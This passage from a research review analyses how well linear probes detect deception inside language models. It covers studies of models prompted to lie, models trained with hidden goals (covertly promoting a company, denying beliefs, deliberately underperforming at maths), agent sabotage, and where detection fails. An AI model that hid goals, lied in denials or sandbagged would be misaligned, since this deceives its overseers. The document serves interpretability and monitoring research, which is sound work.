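Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, studied longer texts. They had six models from the Qwen2.5 family write persuasive arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes on the last token of each argument to detect the deceptive ones. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way up and declined slightly after that.

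Accuracy was higher in larger models, rising from near chance at 1.5 billion parameters to 70–80% at 7 and 14 billion. It exceeded 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning. Small models may not represent deception clearly, or they may be unable to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, in which case they would process deceptive and honest arguments similarly. The smallest model also followed instructions to deceive less often. An evaluator classified 66.5% of its responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The finding about reasoning depends on a single model, since the other reasoning model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

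Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception. Their probes may have learned to detect false conclusions, which would make them closer to truth probes.

### How many directions carry the signal?

Boxo and colleagues then used *iterative null-space projection* to count the directions a probe can use to detect a deceptive argument. They trained a probe, removed its direction from every activation and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until accuracy fell to chance, which took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in both the 14-billion-parameter one and the larger reasoning model.

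The method can't show that these models have 20 to 100 separate representations of deception. With only two groups, removing a single direction is always enough if that direction is the difference between their averages. The groups then have the same average, and no linear probe can achieve a lower log loss on that data than a constant guess.

The method takes more rounds because a trained probe usually doesn't point along that difference. As Marks and Tegmark explain, logistic regression tilts a probe away from other features that would interfere with it. If every probe were at 60 degrees to the remaining difference, each round would leave $\sin 60° \approx 87\%$ of it. After 20 rounds, $0.87^{20} \approx 6\%$ would remain, even if the model had used only one direction.

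The count does show that many different probes can detect the signal, so removing one probe's direction is a poor way to remove the concept. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) repeated the procedure on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. For lies such as pretending to be human, it hardly changed the AUROC at 66% of depth, from 0.84 for an ordinary probe to 0.82 with the projection.

### The best depth depends on the lie

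If deception had one representation that formed at one depth, a probe trained on some lies should detect other lies at that depth. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. They also trained a new probe for each kind of lie, using activations recorded after the model was asked whether its last response had been deceptive. The table shows AUROC for logistic regression.

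| Kind of lie | Transferred probe, 20% | Transferred probe, 66% | New probe, 20% | New probe, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be human, for example | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers about dangerous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

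The results don't support Moustafa and colleagues' conclusion that lies about dangerous topics are easier to separate in the earlier layer. The deeper layer's AUROC of 0.31 becomes 0.69 if the probe's sign is reversed, which is slightly better than the 0.64 at 20% of depth. The new probes also did at least as well in the deeper layer for every kind of lie. Depth mainly changed how well the direction of the lies in the training set matched that of the lies in the test. The labels are another problem. In the wrong-answer dataset for a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, 34% of the examples marked as lies failed an automated check of their labels.

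That check comes from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which also re-examines the best-known probe for *strategic deception*, meaning deception in pursuit of a goal. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained this probe at one layer on factual statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction, then averaged its score over all the tokens of a response. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

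Cooney and colleagues found that the code Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released for their deception probe set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges whole responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the rate can vary a lot with small changes, such as using a different layer, so their result is weak evidence about the depth at which deception becomes linearly available.

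Cooney and colleagues also tested the method on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. One kind uses the belief that the user is a woman when translating into French, but denies this belief when asked. The hidden belief appears in the models' written reasoning, which is evidence that the denial is a lie and not just a learned phrase. On these models, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest answers) was 0.52, barely above chance, compared with 0.85 for prompted lies. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold was no longer in the right place.

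### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results with FIBS, a larger and more varied training set. About half of its 163,016 conversations contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier or widely known. The probes read six layers, at 30, 42, 55, 67, 80 and 90% of depth, and combine them into one score. The best probes detected secret sabotage by AI agents in one set of simulated tasks with an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above that of the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions.

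The combined scores can't show where the signal appears, but the training losses give some indication. The researchers trained the simpler probes separately at each of six layers, and the highest loss was 0.51 nats, compared with 0.69 for always guessing 50%. Every probed layer from 30% of depth upwards therefore had at least 0.18 nats of usable information, as defined earlier, or about a quarter of a bit out of a possible one. This figure is rough because it comes from the training data.

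Three tests used lies that can't be identified by comparing the model's words with the conversation:

- Hidden goals: Eight trained models denied having particular goals. The denial was a lie if the model had been trained to have that goal and honest if it hadn't.
- Elicited beliefs: The researchers kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that made it switch. The new answer contradicts what the model apparently believes.
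- Political falsehoods: Models developed in China answered sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not.

The most flexible probe had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on hidden goals for five of the eight models. Its AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 for two models that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperformed at maths. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on political falsehoods, except on the smallest model. The most flexible probe was almost perfect on elicited beliefs for Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters.

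One of the trained models shows that the probes respond to more than the wording of a denial. It secretly promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to users on a free plan, and it denies this to both groups. At the same false-alarm rate, a probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in conversations with free users, the model may in a sense believe that it has no hidden goal.

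For the hidden goals, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the denial, filled in an answer and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The probe may therefore have detected a judgment that the model formed only when asked. A simple baseline, the model's own preference for admitting the lie over denying it, supports this reading because its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.91, the same as the probe's. Neither result shows that the model represented its denial as a lie while writing it.

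Yang and colleagues tested implied lies by giving the model roles such as a salesperson on commission, without telling it to deceive anyone, and it sometimes lied. The truth direction reversed in these runs too. A classifier trained on the layer-by-layer paths of instructed lies had 68% accuracy in these tests, compared with 82% for one trained on the implied lies themselves. Some of what the first classifier learned must therefore be more general than a reaction to the word "lie", although the prompt still gave the model a reason to deceive.

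### Why do probes often peak in the middle?

| What the probe was trained to detect | Token position | Depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of plain city statements | End of the statement | Nearly perfect from 13%, but reversed by "not" until after 31% | Poulis and colleagues |
| Truth of simple equations | End of the statement | Weak at 38%, clear by 78% | Poulis and colleagues |
| Answer the model is told to give | Just before the answer | Peaks at 44% (Llama) and 50% (Gemma) | Long and colleagues |
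| Argument for a wrong answer | End of the argument | Peaks at about 67% | Boxo and colleagues |

One explanation for a peak in the middle layers is that the concept forms there. The best evidence for this is the experiment with "not", where the early layers hold a simpler property and the middle layers turn it into one that tracks truth. There is no comparable evidence for deception.

A second possibility is that the probe relies on the topic or style of the texts, and that these become readable in the middle layers. Topic can't explain the results of Long and colleagues, who always tested their probes on topics left out of training. Style is a more serious concern for the study of arguments, because a model may write differently when it defends a wrong answer.

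Thirdly, the late layers may shift to predicting the next token, as the Jacobian lens shows in Claude. This could explain a decline in accuracy after the peak but not the rise before it. It fits two of the studies. In one, true and false city statements stayed separate up to Llama's last layer at the position where the next token is the answer. In the other, accuracy declined at the end of a finished argument, where the next token has little to do with honesty. But the truth of equations kept getting easier to read through the late layers at the full stop, where the next token isn't a verdict either, so predicting the next token doesn't always hide a concept.

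Researchers could separate the explanations with a few comparisons:

- To test for style, they could train a text-only classifier on the same arguments, and also train probes at every layer for an unrelated property of those arguments, such as their formality. If the style probes rise and peak at the same layers and the text alone gives the label away, the peak is poor evidence about deception.
- To test the effect of the next token, they could add one of two endings to the same argument, one that asks for a verdict on its honesty and one that leads to a fixed word. A decline only with the fixed word would point to next-token prediction.
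- To find where the answer forms, they could train probes for truth, the instruction and the answer on all four kinds of instructed run together, in equal numbers. If the model combines the first two to produce the answer, the answer should become linearly available last.

The pairs of identical denials from Hollinsworth and colleagues are the most promising material for studying deception that the model initiates itself. Applying a separate probe at each layer to the denial, before any follow-up question, would show whether the model already represents the denial as false and from which layer.
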